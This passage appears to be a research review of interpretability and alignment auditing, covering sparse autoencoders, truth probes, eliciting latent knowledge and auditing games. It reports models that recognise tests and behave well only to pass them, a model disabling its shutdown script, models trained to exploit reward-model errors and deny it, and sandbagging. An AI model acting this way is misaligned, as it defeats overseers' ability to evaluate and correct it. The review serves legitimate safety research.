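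Later work makes it unlikely that the persona is a quirk of one SAE. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the comparison on four open models. Steering an aligned model with a single feature made as many as 62 per cent of its answers misaligned, and steering could also bring misaligned models back to near-normal rates of misalignment. When the researchers searched a million web documents for text linked to these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) lists several studies that found the same kind of representation using different methods. Its own method extracts the representation before anyone has trained a misaligned model, which supports the idea that fine-tuning uses something already present.

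Wang and colleagues call their case relatively straightforward because they already knew what the bad behaviour was, another model could easily recognise it, and the fine-tuning was brief. In a partial test of a harder case, they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, without the prompts that reveal misalignment. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100, but an investigator would have had to recognise their importance. Auditing games test more directly whether investigators can find a behaviour that nobody has described to them.

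### How the laboratories responded

The DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and later concluded that it had measured progress badly. It had tried to improve reconstruction at a given level of sparsity, but could not say how a somewhat smaller error would be useful. In *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*, the team says it learned far more from proxy tasks, measurable tasks that stand in for a real safety goal. One such task was testing whether SAE probes generalise.

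Around the start of December 2025, the team announced that it was moving to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. It no longer aims to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. Instead, it starts from a safety problem, chooses a proxy task and tries the simplest methods first, including prompting and reading the model's written reasoning.

*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) supports the change with an example from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests and found a misalignment rate of 0 per cent. But the model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. When researchers subtracted a direction for its awareness of being tested from its activations, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. According to the DeepMind team, SAEs did no better than this ordinary steering vector, despite years of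 work on finding cleaner directions.

One of DeepMind's investigations needed no access to the model's internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read its reasoning and found confusion about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

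The team still describes SAEs as "a powerful tool for unsupervised discovery". Its examples include the discovery that a model represents whether it knows facts about a person or thing. But when researchers already know what they want to study, the team recommends building a dataset for it. The team cut back its SAE research because the method did not seem useful enough to justify the field's investment in it.

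One reader objected that choosing projects by expected impact steers people away from important scientific discoveries, which often come from open-ended curiosity. In reply to a similar objection, the team said that this might be true and that its members disagree about how much basic research to do. It still thinks that such research attracts more people than its value warrants.

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic works in a more exploratory way. By DeepMind's account, it investigates interesting behaviours with whatever tools seem promising, including SAE features, probes and steering. It uses objective tasks mainly to check findings at the end, and is wary of letting them guide the research. Anthropic has also continued to develop SAEs. In its *Circuits Updates* for June 2026, Der, Kamath and Thompson of the Anthropic Fellows Program called SAEs "a valuable tool" and presented a new version,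 the turn-averaged SAE.

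## How can anyone show that a model knows more than it says?

A model can know more than it says in at least three ways. It may represent a fact but fail to produce it. It may represent a fact and withhold it, because training rewarded a different answer. It may also use a concept that people don't have.

The evidence needed depends on the kind of hidden knowledge. When a model fails to produce a fact, researchers usually know the right answer already. They have to show that the model's activations indicate that answer and that the model doesn't give it when asked in reasonable ways. To show that a model is withholding a fact, they must also show that it can give the fact under other conditions. They also have to rule out that their method is reading what a person would believe in the same situation instead of what the model represents. When a concept is unfamiliar to people, there is no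 set of right answers to check against. The best available tests are whether the concept affects the model's decisions and whether someone who learns it gets better at the task.

### Decoding is not use

Most of this work relies on probes, which can pick up information that the model doesn't use. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*. AlphaZero's network takes a chess position and estimates who will win. They probed it for imbalance, a score from the chess program Stockfish that depends on the mix of pieces each side has. A linear probe could read imbalance from early layers, but not from the last layer before the network computes its outputs. When they predicted AlphaZero's evaluations from six Stockfish concepts, the weight on imbalance was close to zero, so the network apparently makes the information available but hardly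 uses it to judge the position.

A probe can also compute part of a concept itself instead of only reading it from the network. To check for this, McGrath and colleagues trained the same probes on the raw board and on an untrained network. If a probe does equally well on either of these, training has not made the concept any easier to read.

Researchers can get evidence that a model uses a piece of information by changing its activations and watching the output, as in Anthropic's experiment with the spider and the ant. This is hard to do for a fact the model withholds, because researchers can't trust its output.

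### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this difficulty with an imaginary security system in which an AI controls a vault holding a diamond. One part, the predictor, uses the camera's view and a planned sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show. The system searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people.

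Some of those actions might protect the diamond. Others might tamper with the camera or replace the diamond with a fake, and the video would look just as good. To predict the video correctly, the predictor has to represent the tampering somehow. The problem of getting it to report what it represents is called eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK.

The obvious approach is to add a second output to the predictor, called the reporter, and train it to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can supply the training answers for simple situations where they are sure what happened. Researchers hope the reporter will also answer honestly in situations that people can't follow.

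Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. A direct translator converts the predictor's information into human terms, while a human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from watching the video. In the training examples the person is always right, so both reporters give the same answers and get the same loss. They differ only when people would not notice the tampering. The direct translator then reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is still there. If the labellers make mistakes, training favours the human simulator because it reproduces those mistakes.

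One proposed fix was to reward reporters whose answers are harder to predict or more sensitive to the predictor's internal state. A human simulator gives the same "yes" whether the diamond is real or fake, so it should score badly. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives the counterexample of a reporter that uses the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to pick any story that fits the video. Its answers could vary widely without being more honest.

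These arguments are about the worst case and don't show that ordinary training would produce a human simulator. But they explain why a reporter's accuracy on questions people can answer is weak evidence of its accuracy on questions they can't.

### Looking for truth without labels

If human answers are the problem, one solution is not to use any. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

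CCS starts with a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and makes two texts from it, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". It records the model's activation for each. It then subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" text and the average "No" activation from every "No" text, so that a probe can't succeed just by detecting the last word. A linear probe turns the two results into probabilities, $p^+$ and $p^-$, that each text is true. Training minimises

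$$\big(p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would meet this condition, so the second term rewards confidence. If the probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No", the loss is $0.1^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.05$. If it gives 0.5 to both, the loss is $0^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.25$. To answer the question, CCS averages $p^+$ and $1 - p^-$, which gives a probability of 0.85 for "Yes" in the first case.

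The loss does not determine which end of the direction represents truth, since a probe that reverses every answer can be just as consistent. Burns and colleagues scored each test set both ways and kept the better result, so their evaluation used a little information from the labels.

Across ten datasets and five models, CCS was right 71.2 per cent of the time. Asking the models directly gave 67.2 per cent, after a correction for their bias towards particular answers. A logistic regression trained with labels reached 83.7 per cent. A simpler method, which applies PCA to the differences between paired activations and uses no consistency loss, reached 70.1 per cent. The accuracy of CCS therefore seems to come mostly from the paired texts.

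The most interesting test put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one. This lowered the accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent. The model seems to have still represented the right answers when its output got worse. But Burns and colleagues note that correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the model, so the unusual prompt rather than the false answers may have caused the drop. Most of the other models were not misled, and the study did not test any model that was actively lying.

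### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that the CCS loss can't single out knowledge. A probe can track any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains the letter k, by giving $p^+ = 1$ and $p^- = 0$ when the property is present and the reverse when it is absent. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always zero, so the loss is zero, the same as for a probe that detects truth perfectly.

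The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training will find them. To test whether it does, Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments on film reviews with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. They added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the others. The unsupervised methods could no longer tell positive reviews from negative ones better than chance. Methods based on PCA and clustering mostly separated the prompts by the added word instead, and so did many of the CCS probes.

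The banana example is unlike a real dataset, so they also tried inserting a character's opinion, such as "Alice thinks it is positive". The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the tone of the review. They may have been detecting whether the two labels in the prompt, each "positive" or "negative", matched, rather than a representation of Alice's beliefs.

A third experiment avoids that explanation. The task was to identify the topic of a text. The prompt showed Alice answering correctly except when the topic was companies, where she always gave the wrong answer because she disliked capitalism. She gave no opinion on the final text. Almost half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, still predicted Alice's wrong answer for companies while doing well on other topics.

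This failure is an example of the human simulator problem in a working system. Representing what different people and groups believe helps a model predict internet text, and those beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) traces the failure to an assumption in CCS. The method removes the most prominent difference between the paired texts, their last word, and assumes that the next most prominent difference is knowledge.

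Logistic regression trained on labelled examples worked well in all of these experiments. But it needs correct answers for training, and these are missing where a model's abilities exceed those of the people checking it. In those cases, a probe trained on easy examples with trustworthy labels needs to still work on difficult ones where the model's output is false.

### Quirky models

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built a test for this. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 12 datasets, making 96 "quirky" models. These models answer correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and make a systematic error when it contains "Bob". In the addition task, the error is accepting sums whose first digit is one too high. Given "25 + 30 = 65", the model should answer "False" for Alice and "True" for Bob.

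On Alice's prompts, the model's output matches the truth, so a probe trained on them could learn to track either. On Bob's prompts, where the two can differ, the probes in the middle layers mostly continued to track the truth, while some in later layers switched to tracking the output.

To measure this, Mallen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance a probe recovered:

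$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{AUC} - \text{AUC}_{\text{floor}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{ceiling}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{floor}}}$$

The floor is the score of a probe trained on Bob's answers, and the ceiling is the score of a probe trained on the correct labels in Alice's prompts. The best method recovered 89 per cent of the gap between them. In a harder test, the probes were trained only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best one scored 0.79, recovering about three quarters of the gap between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87.

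CCS recovered 54 per cent when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15 per cent when trained on all the data, including Bob's hard questions. CCS was attractive mainly because it could learn from questions nobody can answer, but including the hard questions made it much worse here.

Given the right labels, a probe could read the truth from the last layer almost as well for Bob as for Alice (0.862 against 0.867), although the model had learned to say something else for Bob. In the addition task, this may be because the model needs the true sum to work out Bob's wrong one. That doesn't explain the result for reviews, where the best probe recovered 92 per cent of the gap even though Bob's rule was just to look for positive words, which doesn't require judging the review.

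Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect that something was wrong without working out the right answer. They recorded the probes' outputs in every layer on Alice's easy questions and flagged examples whose outputs departed from the pattern. This detector separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUC of up to 0.95. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes a similar strategy for the vault, where it might distinguish a real diamond from one that only appears on camera.

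Bob is an easy test case, however, because a single word triggers the errors, the errors follow simple rules, and nothing in training rewarded the models for hiding the truth from a probe. Models trained to keep particular secrets more closely resemble a model that deliberately withholds what it knows.

### Do truth probes carry over to new cases?

More recent studies have tested truth probes on a wider range of statements, with mixed results. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple factual statements and tested them on the same kind of statement with "not" added. From layer 4, the probes were almost perfect on the original statements. But in layers 4 to 10 their AUC on the negated ones was about zero, so they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. A probe that detected whether a city and a country belong together would make this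 mistake, because Paris and France still belong together in "Paris is not in France". The problem, which testing on the original kind of statement alone could not have revealed, went away in the middle layers.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) compared five types of truth, including logical, fictional and ethical truth, as well as several kinds of dishonesty. Probes carried over well between most of them but failed on two forms of lying, one of which was sycophantic. The paper proposes that models have both general truth directions and ones that apply only in particular areas. The angle between two probes' directions, adjusted for how the activations vary, predicted almost perfectly how well one probe would work on the other's data ($R^2 = 0.98$). Training a base model into a chat model moved sycophantic lying further from the other types. This is a problem for lie detection,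 because sycophantic answers are a common case of a model's output differing from what it represents.

Fine-tuning doesn't necessarily break a truth probe. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted one direction on Qwen3-32B, using statements about cities and Spanish translations along with their negations. The direction still worked in 15 fine-tuned versions of the model, with AUCs between 0.94 and 1.00 on new statements. But at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, it typically caught only half of the cases it should have, which isn't good enough for a monitor that checks millions of answers.

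Researchers also disagree about whether models represent truth along a single direction. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (November 2026) cites three recent studies: one reports that a simple linear probe matches more complex ones, another that small non-linear networks do better, and a third that truth occupies several dimensions that change with a model's size and knowledge. The paper still describes transfer between datasets as a challenge.

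### Answers that never come out

A probe that classifies single statements may be detecting uncertainty rather than knowledge. A model can represent that an answer is probably wrong without representing the right one. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, therefore defined knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones for the same question. If $S$ is a method of scoring answers and $\Omega$ is the set of all pairs of a right answer $a$ and a wrong answer $\tilde a$ to question $q$, then

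$$K = \frac{1}{|\Omega|} \sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega} \mathbb{1}\big[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)\big]$$

A method for ranking a model's answers can be scored by the share of pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, that it puts in the right order. External methods use only the probabilities that the model gives to its output, while internal methods can use its activations. The model has hidden knowledge if an internal method scores clearly higher than every external one.

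The study asked three models with at most 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if it was missing. They compared the model's probability of producing each answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability of replying "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. The internal method was a linear probe trained on other questions.

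One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58. It is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma 2 9B gave these scores:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of producing it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
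| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The probe ranked every pair correctly, but it gave even the best answer a probability below one half, so it would have rejected every answer if used to judge each one separately.

The probe beat all the external methods for every model and type of question. Its $K$ was on average 40 per cent higher than the best external method's, with a gap ranging from 14 per cent for Llama to 57 per cent for Gemma. In 7.2 per cent of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate even though none of the 1,000 samples was right and the model gave the correct answer a probability below 1 per cent.

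This knowledge is hard to use. Letting the probe choose among the 1,000 samples raised accuracy from 21.2 to 23.7 per cent. Accuracy would have reached 32.0 per cent if the correct answer had always been among the samples.

The evidence is strong that activations carry information that the usual ways of asking don't reveal. The evidence that the facts are hidden is weaker, because the definition requires the probe to beat every possible external method and Gekhman and colleagues tried three. Asking "True or false?" did much better than the other two, and it accounts for Llama's small gap. A better prompt might narrow the gap further. The probe could also have learned what correct answers to these four types of question tend to look like, without the model storing each fact. As with imbalance in chess, the ranking doesn't show that anything else in the model uses the information.

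### Chess concepts that people lack

AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself, so it found any human concepts in its network on its own. McGrath and colleagues used 100,000 positions from human games to train probes for each concept at every layer and at successive stages of AlphaZero's training. Many concepts became readable after about 32,000 of the million training steps. When the researchers predicted AlphaZero's evaluations from only the number of each type of piece, the piece values settled close to those in chess books.

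Most of the human concepts appeared in the first half of the network, and most of the patterns that another method found in later layers were unexplained. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched those later layers for concepts that people could learn (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025).

AlphaZero picks a move by searching ahead, which produces a preferred line of play and others that it rejects. Schut and colleagues assumed that some concept explains the preference. They looked for a direction $v$ along which the activations in the preferred line, $z_t^+$, score at least as high as those in a rejected line, $z_t^-$, at every step:

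$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^+ \ge v \cdot z_t^- \ \text{ for all } t$$

Minimising the L1 norm favours directions that use few of the network's neurons. A direction of all zeros would satisfy the condition as written, so a working version must also exclude it. To focus on concepts that AlphaZero learned late, the researchers used only positions where two strong versions of it disagreed about the best move.

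Next they checked whether each concept could be taught. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final one on fewer than 20 per cent of the positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. As a control, they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped much less. This stage eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidate concepts.

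The check for novelty compared AlphaZero's games with those of human grandmasters. For each set of games, Schut and colleagues found the main directions in AlphaZero's activations and tried to rebuild $v$ from them. They kept a concept only if the directions from AlphaZero's games rebuilt $v$ with less error than those from human games, however many directions they used. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining candidates, so fewer than 2 in 100 passed both checks. A concept that passes is more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones, but some player may still have thought of it.

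There is also some evidence that AlphaZero uses directions of this kind. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports that amplifying a concept's direction in the network made AlphaZero's moves fit the concept better.

### Teaching four grandmasters

Four current or former world champions took part in the human test. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. They never saw a name or description of any concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

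| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the grandmasters went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles (25 per cent) to 24 of 51 (47 per cent). In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move weakened the black king, which made a queen sacrifice work several moves later. This grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept beforehand and two of four afterwards.

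Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because if each concept counts as one observation, whole-number changes with this pattern and average must have a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain could still be statistically significant, but it is less certain than the paper suggests.

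The bigger problem is that the study had no control group. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, or the players may have learned to expect strange moves from AlphaZero without learning any particular concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities and call the study a proof of concept, though they think that learning to expect strange moves is less likely to affect elite players, who look for unusual ideas anyway. Each grandmaster also studied different concepts, so a larger improvement could mean that the concept was easier to teach or that the player learned faster. A second group of grandmasters could have studied unrelated AlphaZero positions, as the student network did in its control test. Without that comparison, the better scores show that strong players can learn something from AlphaZero's solutions, but not that they learned the concepts the researchers had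 extracted.

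## Which tools uncover a secret a model was trained to keep?

Researchers had no known correct answers to check AlphaZero's chess concepts against. They can create a known answer by training a model to keep a secret they have chosen. They then give the model to auditors who don't know what to look for and measure how often the auditors uncover the secret with each tool.

### A hidden objective in Claude 3.5 Haiku

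The best-known test is the auditing game in Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). Chatbots learn partly from a reward model, a second AI that scores their answers by imitating human judgments. The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They taught Claude 3.5 Haiku that reward models make these errors, then trained it to exploit 47 of them.

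The model also began to exploit the other five, as well as new errors that the researchers described to it during testing. These behaviours have nothing in common except that reward models supposedly score them highly, which is good evidence that the model had learned a general objective of getting high scores from reward models. At first it readily admitted this, but the researchers trained it not to, partly by teaching it that reward models penalise such admissions.

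Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how it was made. After an open-ended period, the organisers told each team about one of the 52 habits and asked them to find its cause and other habits with the same cause. The three teams that had a sample of the training data traced the habits to errors in the reward model and identified the 52. The fourth team, which was not allowed to see the data, failed.

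The documents about reward models made up a very small part of the data, but finding them was the breakthrough, because a team could then read the list of errors or ask the model for everything it knew about them. Without the documents, a team first had to think of asking about reward models. Seeing the model add chocolate to an omelette wouldn't lead a team to that question, and the model had learned not to reveal the connection. Its output did contain some clues. It rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 out of 10, and when auditors supplied the opening words of its answer, it sometimes revealed that it was avoiding the subject of reward models.

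The best-performing team found the documents after one researcher worked for 90 minutes with an SAE. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI assistant with worrying behaviours and looked through the active features. One feature was most active on training passages about reward-model errors.

Anthropic found a simpler explanation than a hidden thought, which is that the sentence and the documents are both about AI systems behaving badly. Semantic search, which ranks texts by how close their meaning is to a query, found the documents equally well from the same sentence.

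SAEs did better when the investigation started from a symptom, such as an omelette recipe with chocolate in it. Semantic search on that recipe returns other recipes. The SAE features active while the model wrote it included some for reward-model errors, and switching these on and off showed that they helped cause the model to add chocolate. This is an advantage over searching the data, though the SAE had a head start because it had been trained on the documents.

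Anthropic later set AI agents the same task. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that one agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools solved the game 13 per cent of the time. Agents tended to fixate on an early idea, but pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42 per cent. Interpretability tools and semantic search were key to winning. The researchers had used this game to develop the agent, so the rates may be too high.

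Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the secretive model from Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. They also trained it on many attempts to make it confess, and it almost never confessed afterwards. Two methods that made the original model write outside its assistant role had exposed information about reward-model errors in 1.2 and 11.4 per cent of samples, but both rates were close to zero on the new model.

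Sheshadri and colleagues used an SAE that Goodfire had trained on the original Llama, without the documents about reward models. One of the 20 features they examined was still active on those documents and wherever the model exploited an error, for example by adding a needless decimal point, recommending a film or reminding the user to vote. But in the original Llama this feature responds mainly to technical text such as chemistry, with some material on machine learning, so an auditor reading its usual label would hardly have thought of reward models. The replication did not include an auditing game, so it is unclear whether the feature would have helped an auditor.

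### Twenty secret words

It is easier to see how the tools work when the secret is simpler. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B to describe a secret word without saying it, as players do in the board game Taboo. Each version had its own word, which it had to infer because the training conversations contained only hints and wrong guesses. The models also learned not to confirm the word when someone guessed it.

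To give a good hint about "smile", a model presumably has to represent smiling while it avoids the word. The SAE method looks for that representation:

1. Ask the model for a hint and record its activations at layer 32 for every token of the response.
2. Pass them through a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 features.
3. Average each feature's strength over the whole response and keep the strongest one, or the strongest five.
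4. Turn each of these features into a word.

When the secret word was "smile", feature 9936 was strongly active on several tokens of a response that never used the word. In the last step, the researchers used a prepared table that matched features to words. An auditor without such a table would have to guess the word from the features' labels, which would add another source of error.

The logit-lens version averages each token's probability at the same layer and ignores tokens the model has produced. The table compares both methods with methods that use only the model's output. Each model got ten prompts.

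| Method | Models whose word it found at least once | Correct guesses overall |
|---|---|---|
| Asking directly | 0% | 0% |
| More elaborate prompts | 17.5% | 2.4% |
| Supplying the start of the answer, before any hints | 15% | 2% |
| Supplying the start of the answer, after three turns of play | 70% | 57.5% |
| Another model guessing from the hints | 95% | 54.5% |
| Logit lens, one guess | 35% | 16.5% |
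| Logit lens, five guesses | 75% | 35% |
| SAE, one guess | 35% | 12% |
| SAE, five guesses | 55% | 35% |

The simplest way to find the secret word was to play the game, because good hints reveal it. Cywiński and colleagues put little weight on this result, since a model with a hidden objective would not give hints about it. Of the two white-box methods, the logit lens had an advantage because every secret was a single token.

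### Three kinds of secret

Later in 2025, much of the same team trained models to keep three kinds of secret for *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025). The first kind of model hid a word, as before. The second followed a hidden instruction, such as replying in Polish, that came with each prompt in base64. The third answered as though the user were a woman, or in another version a man, while denying that it knew the user's gender.

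A smaller model acted as the auditor. It saw a single exchange and the output of one tool, then guessed the secret. To choose SAE features for it, the researchers corrected a weakness of simple averaging, which favours features that are active on almost everything. If $\bar f_j$ is a feature's average strength on the selected tokens and $d_j$ is the share of all text on which it is active, then

$$\text{score}_j = \bar f_j \cdot \log\frac{1}{d_j}$$

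A feature with an average strength of 5 that is active on half of all tokens scores about 3.5. A feature with an average strength of 1 that is active on 1 token in 1,000 scores 6.9, so it ranks higher.

The white-box tools clearly helped on ordinary prompts. The logit lens raised the auditor's success on the secret word from 42 to 84 per cent, and SAE labels raised its success on gender from 52 to 85 per cent. The same tools were of little or no use on the models before they were trained to keep secrets, so the tools were evidently detecting the secrets.

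Uncovering the secret was harder when the auditor asked about it directly, because the models usually refused. In the table of results below, the figures for the instruction are scores out of 100 for how close the best of five guesses came to its meaning. A random guess about gender would be right half the time.

| What the auditor gets besides the exchange | Secret word | Hidden instruction | User's gender |
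|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1% | 13 | 50% |
| Logit lens | 4% | 21 | 66% |
| Tokens most similar to the activations | 3% | 52 | 58% |
| Labels of SAE features | 1% | 26 | 87% |
| Tokens most similar to SAE features | 3% | 42 | 61% |
| Responses with noise added to the activations | 1% | 17 | 57% |
| An answer whose opening the auditor supplies | 4% | 96 | 95% |
| Text the model writes in the user's role | 7% | 97 | 98% |

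A black-box method did best for all three secrets. The result in the last row may be because concealment training applies mainly to the assistant's role, so it has less effect when the model writes the user's lines. The best white-box method depended on the secret. SAE labels suited gender, a broad concept, but were almost useless for finding one exact word.

No tool worked well on the secret word. The white-box methods did poorly because a model can refuse a direct question without representing the word in its activations. These methods succeed when the model is asked for a hint, because it then uses the word internally.

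In the first draft of the paper, the white-box methods did best on the secret word. Cywiński and colleagues traced this to the small, narrow training sets, which had biased the models' activations towards their secrets. When they added ten times as much unrelated chat to the training data, the white-box lead disappeared. The earlier Taboo models learned from game conversations alone, so the logit-lens and SAE scores in that study may also be too high.

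### Does a good tool help the auditor?

In these tests, the auditor only has to interpret a tool's output. A real audit also requires deciding which tools to use, what to try them on and when to stop. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 56 models built from Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour, the models combine two ways of instilling it (example conversations or documents that describe it) with two kinds of training against confession, the stronger of which also penalises confessions explicitly.

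An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model, then made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any guess was right. The agent could always use ordinary chat, and in most conditions it also had one other tool. In the strongest versions of three black-box tools, a helper model wrote many varied inputs and returned all the results at once.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
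|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with a helper | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's turns, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Supplying the start of the answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Conversations collected by Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

SAEs and the logit lens helped little on any type of model. On models trained on documents with the weaker concealment training, the five white-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average. With the stronger concealment training, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points. No tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points on the hardest models, which had learned their behaviour from example conversations and had the stronger concealment training.

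SAEs did help with one model, which was sceptical of AI regulation. With chat alone, the agent discovered this in 1 run out of 16. With an SAE, it succeeded in 8, after features for AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about policy. But it succeeded in 15 runs with plain-text continuation and a helper, and in 14 with activation oracles, which are models trained to describe activations in words.

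Sheshadri and colleagues describe a "tool-to-agent gap", in which a tool produces good evidence without improving the agent's success rate. Sometimes the agent barely used the tool. For example, it never tried plain-text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Other tools distracted the agent. Steering towards honesty made models admit to faults they did not have, which the agent then investigated. Agents that had read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone.

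In other runs, the agent had the right evidence and still missed the answer. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, which is a strong hint, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding. Better agents should waste less evidence, and Haiku 4.5 is far from the strongest model now available. Still, a tool's good score when tested on its own is weak evidence that it will improve an audit.

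### Models that underperform on purpose

A model could also hide an ability by doing badly on tests of it, which researchers call sandbagging. If it hid a dangerous ability, its developer might release it with too few safeguards. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team built five models and another tried to work out which were sandbagging.

The builders trained two of the five models, Cedar and Oak, to imitate the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B unless the prompt contained a particular trigger. Both were based on Llama 3.3 70B. Cedar did this on many kinds of task and Oak only on hacking challenges. The other three models were harmless, but two of them had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that might arouse suspicion.

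The auditors spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and running probes for deception. They were right about only one model, Oak. They recommended Cedar as the only model fit to deploy and rated all three harmless models as more than 90 per cent likely to be sandbagging. One of the harmless models, Yew, was Llama 3.1 8B with extra layers that did nothing. The auditors already had Llama 3.1 8B as their trusted baseline, but they expected Yew to perform better because it looked bigger.

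The probes gave consistently higher scores on Cedar, but they also reacted to double negatives, and the auditors did not trust them enough to rely on them.

In a second phase, the auditors could train the models. A single worked example of a test question restored Cedar's performance. The auditors now judged Cedar and one harmless model correctly, but changed their minds about Oak and ended with two right out of five, slightly worse than chance. They had run out of time before training Oak on the hacking challenges, which would have raised its score there by 35 percentage points. Harmless models sometimes improved too, by 10 points in one case, so this kind of training is better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it.

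Taylor and colleagues examined SAEs only after the game. Some of the most active features in Cedar and Oak had suspicious labels, such as programming errors, hedging and refusal. But when the original Llama took the same tests, its most active feature was labelled as refusing unethical requests, although the model was not refusing anything. An auditor relying on such labels could easily have flagged a model with no secret. The team remained divided over whether SAEs would have helped.

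Auditors have done much better when a model isn't trying to hide. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (January 2026) reported in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* that a person working with an automated agent identified all three models that had been trained to sabotage Anthropic but not to conceal it, and flagged neither of two harmless models.

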